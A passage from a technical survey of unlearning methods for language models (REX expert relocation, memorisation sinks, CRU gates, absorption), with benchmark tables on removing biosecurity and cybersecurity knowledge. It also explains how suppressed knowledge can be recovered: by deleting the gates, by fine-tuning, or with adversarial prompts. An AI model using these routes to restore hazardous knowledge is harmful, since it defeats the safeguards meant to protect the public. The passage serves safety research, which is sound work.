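However, redirection accounts for only part of the improvement. Schoepf and colleagues multiplied the two accuracies to get a single score. NPO alone scored 56.4 and REM scored 73.4. Fine-tuning on the remaining data and continuing NPO, without redirection, scored 69.8.

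REM also did best in a small vision transformer with four blocks. Schoepf and colleagues argue that the same added units would fit transformers for other kinds of data, but they tested only image classifiers. A classifier that unlearns a bad label can rely on what it learned from thousands of correctly labelled images. Removing a fact about a virus from a language model is a different task, because the model's other knowledge may help it reconstruct the fact.

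### Copying the experts that forget text uses

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge inside pretrained language models. Their method, developed at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is called REX, for relocating into removable experts. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which only the few experts with the highest router scores process each token. If $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ for the token vector $x$, the layer computes

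$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{TopK}(r(x))} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),\qquad r(x)=W_r x,$$

where $r(x)$ holds the scores and the weights $g_i(x)$ of the chosen experts add up to 1.

The researchers used three open models: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The Qwen model has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any token. Qwen and Intern-S2 have 40 layers with 256 experts per layer, while Gemma has 30 layers with 128 experts per layer. All three route each token to eight experts per layer, and each layer also has an MLP that processes every token. The forget text covered biosecurity or cybersecurity, and the retain text came from educational web pages.

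REX first counts how often the router chooses each expert on the two kinds of text. It then ranks the experts by the difference,

$$\Delta_i=f_i^{\text{forget}}-f_i^{\text{retain}},$$

and copies the top eight in each layer. An expert chosen for 30% of biology tokens and 28% of general tokens has a difference of only 2 points, so it is probably useful for everything. One chosen for 12% and 2% has a difference of 10 points, and REX would copy that one first. The copies, with a little random noise added, are the forget parameters. Each also gets a copy of the original's row in the router matrix, so it starts with nearly the same scores.

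At this point the knowledge exists twice. REX weakens the originals by multiplying them by a fixed factor between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the model and topic. At full strength, the originals would compete with the copies for biology tokens, and relocation would take much longer. According to Jin and colleagues, setting them to zero would severely damage general ability.

### Masks and routing losses

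In the next stage, relocation, REX trains only the routed experts and the router, and freezes attention, the embeddings and the MLPs that process every token. Parameter-gradient masking lets forget text update only the new experts and the router. Retain text can update only the original experts and the router.

REX also applies retain-side masking, which sets the new experts' scores to $-\infty$ on retain text before the router selects experts. Suppose two original experts score 2.0 and 1.5, a new one scores 1.8, and the router selects two. Without the mask, it would select the experts scoring 2.0 and 1.8, with weights 0.55 and 0.45, but with the mask it selects the two originals, with weights 0.62 and 0.38. The original experts therefore learn to handle general text without the new ones.

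The complete model won't have this mask when people use it, so the router has to learn the division itself. REX adds two losses for this purpose. Let $\bar z$ be the average weight that the new experts would receive without the mask. The mass loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mass}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_f\max(0,\tau_f-\bar z)&\text{on forget text},\\ \lambda_r\max(0,\bar z-\tau_r)&\text{on retain text}.\end{cases}$$

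For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, $\tau_f$ is 0.75 and $\tau_r$ is 0.02. The mass loss penalizes the router if the new experts get less than 75% of the weight on forget text or more than 2% on retain text, and is zero otherwise.

A small average weight can still hide a new expert that often takes the last of the eight places. The rank loss therefore acts directly on the scores for retain text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\bigl(0,\ \delta-(s_K-h_{\max})\bigr)\bigr].$$

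Here $s_K$ is the lowest score among the original experts that would be chosen if the new ones were absent, $h_{\max}$ is the highest score of any new expert, and the margin $\delta$ is 0.1. In the example, $s_K$ is 1.5 and $h_{\max}$ is 1.8, so the loss is 0.4. The loss becomes zero if the new expert's score falls to 1.4. REX adds the mass loss and 30 times the rank loss to the ordinary next-token loss.

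The original experts might lose their knowledge of biology because they no longer learn from forget text, while training on general text continues to change their weights. No term in the relocation loss directly penalises biology knowledge in these experts, so whatever they lose must come from these weight changes or from the initial weakening.

"Relocating" also overstates what happened in some of the runs. In four of the six combinations of model and topic, including biology on Qwen3.5, the new experts had a learning rate of zero, so they remained frozen copies and the forget text trained only the router. In these runs, REX moved knowledge by duplicating it and then weakening and retraining the originals. The new experts learned from the forget text only for biology on Intern-S2 and Gemma 4.

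The routing did become more specialised. On biology text, the new experts' share of the weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76% across the three models. On cybersecurity text, it rose from 15–22% to 35–47%. On general text, their share was much lower, at most 20.2%.

### Ablation, cleanup and reattachment

REX next deletes the new experts and their router rows, an ablation that Jin and colleagues call excision. They then apply RMU, which pushes the model's internal vectors for forget text toward a meaningless direction. This cleanup changes only the remaining expert MLPs and the always-active MLPs in three early layers (5 to 7 for biology on Gemma 4, and 7 to 9 in the other five cases). For cybersecurity on Gemma 4, it changes only the down-projections of the routed experts.

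Developers can put the saved experts back into the cleaned model to make a complete version for authorised users. To train the model further, for example to follow instructions, they fine-tune this complete version without masks, then delete the new experts to get the public version. One fine-tuning run therefore produces both models, as one pretraining run does with routing.

### What WMDP and MMLU measure

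Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP. To avoid publishing dangerous information, Li and colleagues based its multiple-choice questions on precursors, neighbouring topics and components of the hazardous material, and removed questions that were sensitive or subject to export controls. WMDP is therefore a proxy for hazardous knowledge. *ICCU* (2026) reports that WMDP currently has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Pretraining text already contains much of this knowledge, so researchers can test unlearning on an existing model without first teaching it the material, as they must with TOFU.

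MMLU measures general knowledge with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and history to law and medicine. Guessing would score 25%, as on WMDP. WMDP's biology part has 1,273 questions, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a difference of one or two points can easily be chance.

The table gives WMDP and MMLU accuracy before the further fine-tuning. "Complete" is the cleaned model with the new experts reattached, and "ablated" is the same model without them.

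| Model and topic | WMDP: original | WMDP: complete | WMDP: ablated | MMLU: original | MMLU: complete | MMLU: ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 80.8% | 32.4% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 61.9% | 29.6% | 85.0% | 82.4% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 71.0% | 33.6% | 74.3% | 72.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 46.5% | 28.2% | 82.4% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
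| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% | 85.0% | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 38.9% | 29.4% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 71.9% |

On Qwen3.5, ablation lowers the biology score by 48.4 points and MMLU by 2.9, though MMLU ends up 5.2 points below the original model's score. Most of that drop comes from ten biology and health subjects that make up 15% of MMLU, where accuracy falls from 86.9% to 66.9%. Accuracy on all other subjects falls from 81.7% to 79.0%. The pattern is similar on Intern-S2 and Gemma 4.

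Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model lost mainly neighbouring knowledge along with the target, while keeping its general ability. A medical user would still consider this a serious loss. Models trained from scratch with SGTM also lost much more performance on related sciences than on general knowledge.

Removing knowledge can also weaken other skills. On Gemma 4, removing cybersecurity knowledge lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics, from 71.4% to 53.6%. Further fine-tuning raised it to 69.9%.

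### How much the RMU cleanup does

Jin and colleagues ran the steps separately, so we can tell how much of the forgetting comes from ablation and how much from RMU. The table gives WMDP biology scores. The researchers measured those in the last three rows after the same standard fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instruction data, from which they had removed the life-science parts.

| Procedure | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
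|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| REX ablation, no cleanup | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU on the original model | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| REX ablation, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| RMU on the original model, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| REX ablation and RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Complete REX model fine-tuned, then ablated | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

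Before fine-tuning, most of the forgetting comes from RMU. Ablation alone leaves 65% of the above-chance score on Qwen3.5, 67% on Intern-S2 and 84% on Gemma 4. RMU on the original model gets much closer to 25%, and combining it with ablation improves on RMU alone by 4 to 15 points.

The 48.4-point drop on Qwen3.5 is therefore weak evidence of how much knowledge the new experts hold. Before RMU, deleting them lowered the score by only 18.9 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%. RMU lowered the ablated model's score to 32.4%, and reattaching the experts raised it to 80.8%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the new experts store the knowledge.

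Another explanation is that the new experts let tokens bypass the damage from RMU, which changes only three early layers. If a biology token passes through the reattached experts in those layers, it partly avoids the damaged MLPs, and later layers can again use the biology knowledge they store. The new experts probably contain some biology, since deleting them lowered the score even before RMU, but the bypass may account for much of the difference between 18.9 and 48.4. Reattaching the experts in only the three damaged layers would help distinguish the two effects.

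### What survives further training

The ordinary fine-tuning used no life-science data, yet it restored most of what RMU had suppressed in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the ablated and cleaned Qwen3.5, its biology score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, compared with 62.9% before the cleanup. Intern-S2 returned to 64.6%, compared with 64.3% before the cleanup. Some of the suppression remained in Gemma 4, which scored 55.7% after fine-tuning, compared with 70.2% after ablation alone.

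Ablation held up much better. After the same fine-tuning, models given both ablation and RMU scored about 16 points lower on biology than models given only RMU. This is the best evidence that REX removes some knowledge from the retained parameters, because a suppression that unrelated training could easily undo would have disappeared along with the effect of RMU.

Jin and colleagues got the best-known result with a different order of steps. They attached the new experts to the cleaned Qwen3.5, fine-tuned the complete model and then deleted the experts. The ablated model's biology score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the score of a separate RMU baseline rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. That baseline starts from a slightly different score than the RMU control in the table because it changes all the weights in its three layers.

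Jin and colleagues attribute the advantage to the router, which sends tokens related to the target to the new experts, so those experts receive the updates. There may also be a simpler reason. With the new experts attached, Qwen3.5 already answers 80.8% of the biology questions correctly, so repairing the weights that RMU damaged would lower the fine-tuning loss less. Without the new experts, every token has to pass through the damaged weights, and repairing them could lower the loss even on data unrelated to biology.

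The 42.8% figure applies to a company that controls all the training before release. But anyone who downloads the public model gets it without the new experts and will fine-tune it in that form. The closest measurement for that case is 63.0%, from fine-tuning a model that had already been ablated. That is still much better than RMU's 78.3%, but the above-chance part of the score is 65% of the original.

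The order also favours REX over the baselines, because REX deletes its experts after the fine-tuning, while the baselines do all their unlearning before it. A company using RMU could also fine-tune first and unlearn last, and might then release a model that scores close to the 44.1% RMU achieved at the start, though someone else could still bring the knowledge back by fine-tuning that model.

After fine-tuning, REX scored lower on WMDP than every baseline that hadn't badly damaged the model, in all six combinations. The nine baselines included NPO and several ways of raising the forget loss. On biology, REX's lead over the best of them was 19.5 to 33.2 points. On cybersecurity, it was 1.5 to 13.3 points, and the smallest lead, on Gemma 4, could be due to chance. Each training stage used a single random seed, so variation between runs wasn't measured.

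After fine-tuning, the complete models kept most of their hazardous knowledge, scoring 2.3 to 6.0 points lower on WMDP than the original models given the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuning was necessary for Intern-S2, whose biology score was only 61.9% after the experts were reattached and rose to 78.6% after training without life-science data.

### Which part of relocation matters

On Intern-S2, the researchers also switched off individual parts of relocation and measured the biology score after ablation and before any RMU. All four versions started with the same copied experts and the same weakened originals.

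| Parts used in relocation | WMDP biology after ablation | MMLU after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient masks only | 68.4% | 83.3% |
| Gradient masks and retain-side mask | 70.2% | 83.6% |
| Gradient masks and routing losses | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| All three | 64.3% | 82.3% |

The simplest version lowered the score by 15 points from the original 83.4%, compared with 19 points for full relocation. The routing losses probably helped, since adding them lowered the score with or without the retain-side mask. The mask seemed to help only when combined with the routing losses, but a difference of less than 2 points is weak evidence either way.

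All of these versions copied and weakened the experts, so none of them isolates the effect of the gradient masks. Halving the original experts and deleting the copies might produce much of the effect without any training. Testing those two steps alone would show how much of the 15 points comes from the masks.

A separate control shows that the drop in biology score depends on which experts are deleted. Jin and colleagues deleted eight random original experts from each layer of the relocated Intern-S2 model and kept the new ones. The biology score averaged 78.9% over five random choices, compared with 79.4% before the deletion. Deleting the new experts instead lowered it to 64.3%.

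### Knowledge outside the new experts

The 62.9% that remains on Qwen3.5 after ablation could come from the original experts, which relocation doesn't directly train to forget biology. It could also come from attention, the embeddings and the MLPs that process every token, since relocation never changes them. The cleanup later changes those MLPs in three layers, but attention and the embeddings stay frozen until the final fine-tuning.

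Attention could matter a lot for this, because an attention head can retrieve associations learned in pretraining as well as carry information between positions. Training attention on retain text during relocation might weaken some of this knowledge, but every topic depends on attention, so the damage could spread. The experiments don't show how the remaining knowledge is divided between the frozen weights and the original experts. Searching the weights couldn't answer this either, because, as LACUNA points out, there is no ground truth to check the results against.

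Some of the drop from ablation may also come from poor routing. Relocation trains the router at 40 to 60 times the base learning rate. After ablation, the router sends a biology token to the best-scoring original experts, which may no longer be the ones that hold the most relevant knowledge. The knowledge would then still be in the model but hard to reach. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't raise the ablated Qwen3.5 above its score from before the cleanup, which is mild evidence against this. Fine-tuning on biology text would be a harder test.

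Cloud's objection thus holds for most, but not all, of the biology knowledge in these models. REX made a lasting difference of about 16 points in models whose pretraining had not prepared them for knowledge removal. It didn't achieve the clean separation that routing can give a model trained from scratch.

### Compute and dense models

REX takes little compute compared with pretraining. For biology on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, relocation used 164 million tokens of forget text and 109 million of retain text. Roland and colleagues needed about 99 billion tokens of general text to train their 5-billion-parameter model from scratch. Relocation for cybersecurity used only 9 to 12 million tokens because its forget set is much smaller. The total compute also includes counting the experts' frequencies, the RMU cleanup and any search for good settings. The best settings differed between models and topics,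 so developers will probably need to do some tuning.

Relocation doesn't need many more computing resources than ordinary unlearning. The biology baselines trained for 2,142 steps with 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step, or about 280 million tokens in total. The new experts increase the number of routed experts by 3% in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 and by 6% in Gemma 4. Each token still uses eight routed experts, so the complete model needs more memory but barely more computation per token.

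Jin and colleagues tested only mixture-of-experts models, but a dense model, in which every token uses the whole MLP, also has parts that a developer can remove. A dense version of REX could copy the hidden units that respond more strongly to forget text than to retain text, weaken the originals, and train with the same gradient masks. Retain-side masking would work too, by setting the copied units to zero on retain text.

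A dense model has no router, so the new units would be active on every token whenever the complete model was in use, even in general text. The developer would need to add a gate that switches them on for the right text, or train the model to work well with them always on. During later fine-tuning without masks, nothing would direct the updates from biology text specifically to the new units. REM shows that redirection can work in dense networks, but only for bad labels in image classifiers, and Goldman-Wetzler's attempts with language models failed.

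## Activation masks for single documents and learned gates

Activation masking did no better than filtering when the forget set was all of biology, but it works better on narrower tasks. Masking during training can stop a model from storing individual documents word for word in the weights it will keep. A learned mask that stays attached after training can suppress knowledge without changing the model's own weights.

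### Hidden units tied to one example

The method for single documents grew out of work on image classifiers. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images, a tenth of which had a random wrong label. A network can reproduce a wrong label only by memorising that image. Changing an ordinary ResNet-9's answer for a mislabelled image required switching off about 5 units on average, compared with about 16 for a correctly labelled one. The units for mislabelled images were scattered over many layers, so the researchers assigned units for memorisation before training instead of searching for them afterwards.

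Example-tied dropout keeps a fixed share of each layer's units on for every image. Each image also has a small set of further units that are on only when the network trains on that image. After training, the developer switches off all the image-specific units. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this reduced the share of wrong training labels that the network reproduced from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, but accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Most of the correctly labelled images that the network then got wrong were ambiguous or unusual. A network with ordinary dropout, which switches units off at random, still reproduced 99.5% of the wrong labels.

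Wrong labels are easy to target, though, as they were for REM, because their gradients pointed almost directly against those of the correctly labelled images for most of the time the network was memorising them. A memorised page of a novel, by contrast, is consistent with the rest of the training data, and training on it also teaches ordinary English. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes the memory of a whole paragraph as spread over many triggers in the text and entangled with the model's general abilities.

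### Memorisation sinks

*Memorization Sinks* measured how much harder it is to remove memorised natural text than memorised strings of random tokens. The researchers trained a 344-million-parameter transformer from scratch on 20,000 children's stories shown once and 100 shown 128 times. They then used two existing methods to find the hidden units responsible for the repeated stories and switched those units off. This also made the model worse at new stories, though the damage was smaller when the memorised material was random tokens.

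Gradient routing, modelled on the 2024 method, also performed poorly. The repeated stories updated only one group of hidden units, the memorisation units, and all other stories updated only the rest. Even with every unit on, the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did, because most of its units learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorisation units made its predictions worse still, and the damage grew as training went on. Retain-side masking, which this experiment left out, might have prevented the damage from deletion, but the other units still wouldn't have learned from the repeated stories.

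Memorisation sinks are a compromise between sharing everything and sharing nothing. A large share of each MLP's hidden units is on for every document, and the rest form a pool of sinks, which are the forget parameters. Each document has an identifier that determines which sinks are on. For document $d$, the layer computes

$$y = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{shared}} h_j v_j + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{sinks}} m_j(d)\,h_j v_j + c,$$

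where $m_j(d)$ is 1 if sink $j$ is on for that document and 0 if it is off. The document gets the same sinks every time it comes up. In the main experiment, 30% of the hidden units were sinks and the activation ratio $p$, the share of sinks that are on for any one document, was 0.3. With 4,096 hidden units in a layer, that makes about 2,867 shared units and 1,229 sinks, of which each document uses about 369. Two documents therefore have about 30% of their sinks in common. Giving every document its own private sinks would require far more units than any model has.

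After training, the developer sets all the sinks to zero. The shared units have learned from every document, including the repeated ones, with no gradient mask to keep the memorised text out. Any separation therefore has to come from training overwriting what it stored earlier.

### Why the text collects in the sinks

Each time the model trains on a document, it raises the score it gives to the document's next word. Training on a different text reduces that score slightly, because the loss lowers the score of every word that didn't come next and the two texts activate some of the same units. General skills survive this because many texts reinforce them, but only the document reinforces its exact wording.

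*Memorization Sinks* analyses a simplified layer in which the model sees the document $k$ times in $N$ steps. If the quantities below stay constant, the contributions to the score of the memorised word are roughly

$$\text{shared units: } \gamma\bigl[k(1-q)-(N-k)\,\epsilon\, q\bigr], \qquad \text{sinks: } \gamma\bigl[k(1-q)-p\,(N-k)\,\epsilon\, q\bigr].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $q$ is the probability that the model gives the memorised word, and $\epsilon$ measures how similarly two texts activate the units. The formulas differ only in the factor $p$, since the document's sinks are off while the model trains on most other texts. If $k$ is 100, $N-k$ is 20,000, $q$ is 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 0.4, the shared units contribute $19\gamma$ and the sinks $75\gamma$. With an activation ratio of 0.7, the sinks would contribute only $43\gamma$.

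The sinks probably also reduce how much of the document the shared units learn. If the sinks still predict the text well when it next appears, the loss is small and so is the gradient. To check this, the researchers repeated one story every 40 training steps. In an ordinary model, the loss on that story kept rising between appearances and falling again, even late in training. With sinks, the loss stayed lower and fluctuated less.

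### Results on repeated text

An ordinary 344-million-parameter model ended with a loss near zero on the repeated stories. A model trained with sinks, all of which were deleted after training, had a loss on those stories about 66% as high as that of a model that had never trained on them. On new stories, the model with its sinks deleted did about as well as the ordinary one and better than the model trained without the repeated stories.

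The removal is therefore incomplete. If a model that had never seen a story had a loss of 1.5 on it, the ablated model's loss would be about 1.0, so it would give a typical next token a probability of 0.37 instead of 0.22. The remaining advantage might not be enough for the model to recite the story, but *Memorization Sinks* doesn't test whether somebody could extract the text.

The larger experiments used models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 1 and 2 billion tokens. The data was mostly web text, with 5,000 children's stories repeated to compensate for their rarity. After ordinary training, the loss was about 200 times lower on the repeated stories than on new ones. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of that gap, and the models still predicted new stories at least as well as models trained on each story only once.

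The activation ratio mattered mainly when it was high. In the small model, 0.3 worked best of the ratios tried, and at 0.7 the sinks no longer isolated the repeated stories well. Smaller models lost more general performance than larger ones.

The method also depends on recognising repeated documents. The researchers replaced some of the identifiers of repeated stories with random wrong ones. The sinks still worked when 10% of the identifiers were wrong, but failed to isolate the stories properly at 50%. At that rate, half of a story's appearances train sinks that other documents use, and only the shared units are on every time the story appears. In the larger experiments, the identifier was a hash, a number computed from the document's tokens. Changing one token would usually change the hash completely, so a copy with a new title or a corrected typo would count as a different document. Real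 collections contain many such near-copies, and a developer would need to group them first.

Storing a document's wording in the sinks also does not always keep its facts out of the shared units. The sinks can store the fact that someone's father was a florist along with the text if the only source is one much-repeated biography. But if ten articles mention the father's trade, the fact appears under ten different masks, and the shared units learn it much as they learn any other regularity.

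### Using sinks in fine-tuning

None of these experiments started from a pretrained model, but the same problem arises in fine-tuning. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied models that memorised personal details that appeared in their inputs but not in the answers they were trained to give.

A fine-tuner can't simply turn 30% of a pretrained model's hidden units into sinks, since the model already relies on those units. A company fine-tuning on customer letters could instead freeze the model and add two sets of new units whose outgoing weights start at zero. One set would be active for every letter and serve as the retained adapter, and the other would be the pool of sinks. Fine-tuning often makes several passes over the data, so each letter would activate the same sinks repeatedly without deliberate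 repetition.

Each customer, rather than each letter, could have an identifier. *Memorization Sinks* suggests basing identifiers on a document's source or topic as an alternative. With customer identifiers, one person's letters about a heater, a late delivery and a refund would all use the same sinks. An address that appears in all three would be more likely to be stored in those sinks, whereas identifiers for single letters would let the shared adapter learn it.

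The company could delete the whole pool of sinks before releasing the model, because it rarely needs the exact wording of anyone's letters. It would then not have to predict who will ask for deletion. Deleting only one customer's sinks would be riskier, because at an activation ratio of 0.3 it would also remove about 30% of every other customer's sinks. *Memorization Sinks* tested only the deletion of all sinks and left targeted removal to future work. It is also unknown whether overwriting is strong enough in a short fine-tuning run.

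A company that has already fine-tuned without sinks can still look for the responsible units. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) trains a reference model on versions of the text without personal details, and uses it to identify and prune the units in the private model that respond to those details. Without the reference model, it is hard to tell a unit that stores a name from one that represents the surrounding sentence.

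### Gates on a frozen model

*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (CRU) masks activations in a trained model without changing its weights. It attaches small networks to the last four blocks. These networks take the activations for a prompt as input and suppress parts of them when the prompt concerns something from the forget set. Unlike the masks in the methods described so far, CRU's mask stays in place when people use the model, and the amount of suppression depends on the prompt.

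CRU first chooses which entries of the vectors it may suppress. The paper calls these neurons, but they are entries of the vector that leaves a whole block, not hidden units inside an MLP. For each forget example $i$, CRU averages the vector over the tokens to get $\bar a^{(i)}$. It then ranks each entry $j$ by how much this average varies between examples,

$$\sigma^2(j)=\operatorname{Var}_i\bigl(\bar a^{(i)}[j]\bigr),$$

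and by default selects the top 5% in each of the four blocks. This takes one forward pass over a sample of the forget set and no training.

The reasoning is that an entry that hardly varies between forget examples is unlikely to hold their content. But an entry that was high for every forget example and low for everything else would also hardly vary, and it would be an excellent target. Some entries also vary a lot on any text. Ranking entries on retain examples instead selected 27% of the same entries on Llama 3.1 8B and 59% on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Ranking on forget examples still helps, since gating the same number of random entries left the models close to their original state.

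A small two-layer network in each of the four blocks then computes a gate between 0 and 1 for every selected entry at every token, and the model multiplies the entry by its gate. A gate near 0 suppresses the entry, and a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged. If $\bar w_f$ and $\bar w_r$ are the average gate values on forget and retain text, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\bar w_f+\lambda\,(\bar w_r-1)^2,$$

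averaged over the four blocks. The first term closes the gates on forget text. The second penalises the gates for closing on retain text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

If the gates couldn't tell forget text from retain text, they would have to take a single value $w$ on both. The loss would then be $w+\lambda(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at $w=1-1/(2\lambda)$, or 0.5 when $\lambda$ is 1. In the experiment on forgetting 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors, the gates averaged 0.01 to 0.06 on forget text and 0.79 to 0.85 on retain text, so they do respond to the input. They don't open fully on retain text because the squared penalty is weak near 1 (only 0.03 at a gate value of 0.82).

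The loss depends only on the gates, so training needs no gradients through the large model. On Phi-3 Mini, the smallest of the four main models tested, CRU needed 14 GiB of memory, compared with 71 GiB for the methods that retrain the weights. The drawback is that the loss does not specify what the model should output once the gates close.

### How well the gates suppress

The table gives TOFU results for forgetting 1% of the fictitious authors with the default selection of entries. Overlap measures how much of the right answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's answer.

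| Model | Overlap on forget questions: before | After | Overlap on other fictitious authors: before | After | Utility score: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

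CRU worked much better on Qwen than on Phi. The utility score combines nine measures, which can hide damage. On Llama, the score rises slightly even though the model's answers about the authors it was supposed to remember get much worse. On Qwen, an overlap of 0.02 may be too low, since the answers of a model that had never read about an author would normally still share some ordinary words with the right answer.

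TOFU's test compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, CRU passed on three of the four models and narrowly missed on Llama. But this setting has only 40 forget questions, so passing is weak evidence that the two models behave alike. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, CRU's advantage was that it kept the models usable. On Llama, NPO suppressed the forget answers almost completely but reduced the utility score to zero, while CRU kept it at 0.53.

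RWKU, another benchmark, tests knowledge of real, well-known people, whom a model learns about in pretraining. The test of CRU covered 20 of them with Phi-3 Mini, using fill-in-the-blank questions, direct questions and adversarial prompts designed to get around the suppression. CRU reduced average overlap with the right answers from 0.532 to 0.048. It suppressed pretrained knowledge more thoroughly than the competing methods, with an overlap of 0.052 on the adversarial prompts alone, compared with 0.250 for the best of them. But it also lost more general knowledge. MMLU accuracy fell from 68.1% to 63.6%, while the competing methods stayed within a point of the original.

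Gating fewer entries doesn't necessarily preserve more of the model's utility. When the researchers selected only the top 1% of entries on Phi, the TOFU utility score fell from 0.38 to 0.08. They suggest that the gates compensate for having fewer entries by closing further on each one.

### Gating and deletion

*Causal Routing for Unlearning* concludes from tests with adversarial prompts that the knowledge is gone and not just harder to reach. Its appendix contradicts this, because every weight of the original model is preserved "bit for bit" and deleting the gates restores exactly the original model, with all its knowledge. The results do show that the prompts in the benchmark rarely get past the gates, which is useful.

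Undoing CRU therefore takes no training data and almost no computing power, because anyone who has the model's files can run it without the gates. Recovering what RMU suppresses takes more work. An attacker can fine-tune the model or, as *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* showed, remove certain directions from its internal vectors. Deleting memorisation sinks makes recovery harder still, because the deleted weights are no longer in the file and an attacker can use only what the shared units learned.

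A gate can be enough for a hosted model, where users send prompts to a company's servers and get text back, because the company runs the gates and users can't switch them off. The company can also leave them off for authorised users, or remove them if they suppress the wrong thing. This protection fails if somebody steals the weights. It may also fail if customers can fine-tune the hosted model, since training could move the information into entries that the gates don't control. The CRU experiments don't cover fine-tuning by customers or several deletion requests on one model. A gate also doesn't erase a person's data from the company's own files, which someone who makes a deletion request may also want.

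If the developer releases a model's weights, a gate offers almost no protection against anyone who wants the information. The developer also cannot make CRU's suppression permanent by deleting the gated entries, because the model relies on them for other text. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* describes NeuMuter, a 2025 method that instead trains one fixed mask over about 1% of the MLPs' hidden units and applies it to every prompt. If such a mask sets a unit to zero, the developer can delete that unit's weights before release without changing the model's output. However, the unit is then missing for every prompt, including those unrelated to the forget set.

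## When forget examples are missed or mislabelled

Routing during training requires labelled forget examples, and nobody can label them all in a pretraining run. Carefully labelling billions of documents costs too much, so developers rely on keyword lists and small classifiers, which miss passages that are recognisably hazardous only in context. A label also usually covers a whole document, though the material to forget may be one paragraph in a document about something else.

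When a filter misses a document, the model trains on it like any other, and every weight can learn from it. The hazardous-biology classifier mentioned earlier misses only 2% of the relevant documents, but at its published error rates those would still make up about 0.07% of all the training text, or about 7 billion tokens in a run of 10 trillion.

The problem may get worse with scale. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models and their training sets grew. A filter would then have to be more accurate to give a larger model the same protection.

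### How absorption works

Routing can partly make up for missing labels through absorption, in which the forget parameters tend to learn unmarked forget examples as well as marked ones. In Cloud and colleagues' explanation, marked examples first build features in the forget parameters that are useful for the whole topic. These features then help predict unmarked examples on the same topic, which reduces the error and leaves the rest of the network with less to learn.

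Suppose the forget parameters have learned from a marked biography that a woman's father was a florist, and an unmarked newspaper profile repeats this fact. With the forget parameters on, the model gives "florist" a probability $p$ of 0.9, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the word's logit is $p - 1 = -0.1$. With them off, the probability might be 0.001 and the gradient $-0.999$, so the profile would push the retained parameters about ten times as strongly toward predicting "florist".

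Absorption can also work by changing how the update is divided. If the forget parameters respond more strongly to the text than the retained ones do, they take a larger share of what is left to learn. Ward and colleagues call the smaller error inoculation and reserve the term absorption for the larger share.

A small calculation shows how the effects combine. Let one retained unit and one forget unit, with activations $h_R$ and $h_F$, both contribute to a prediction that has to rise by a gap $e$. If only their outgoing weights learn, each gradient step changes a unit's contribution in proportion to the square of its activation. Once training has closed the gap, the retained unit has learned

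$$e \cdot \frac{h_R^2}{h_R^2 + h_F^2}.$$

| State of the forget unit when the unmarked example arrives | Gap $e$ | Learned by the retained unit |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 1 | 1 |
| On, equal response, nothing learned yet | 1 | 0.5 |
| On, equal response, already supplies 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| On, three times the response, content is new | 1 | 0.1 |
| On, three times the response, already supplies 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

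Both effects require the forget unit to be on in the forward pass. If the unit is off, it can't reduce the error and its weights get no gradient, so the retained unit learns everything. This is why SGTM keeps all its parameters on for unlabelled text.

The fourth row matters most for isolated facts. If a fact appears only in an unmarked document, the forget parameters have not learned it from any marked example, so they have not reduced the error on it. The retained parameters are then protected only if the forget parameters respond more strongly to that kind of text.

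### Children's stories with missing labels

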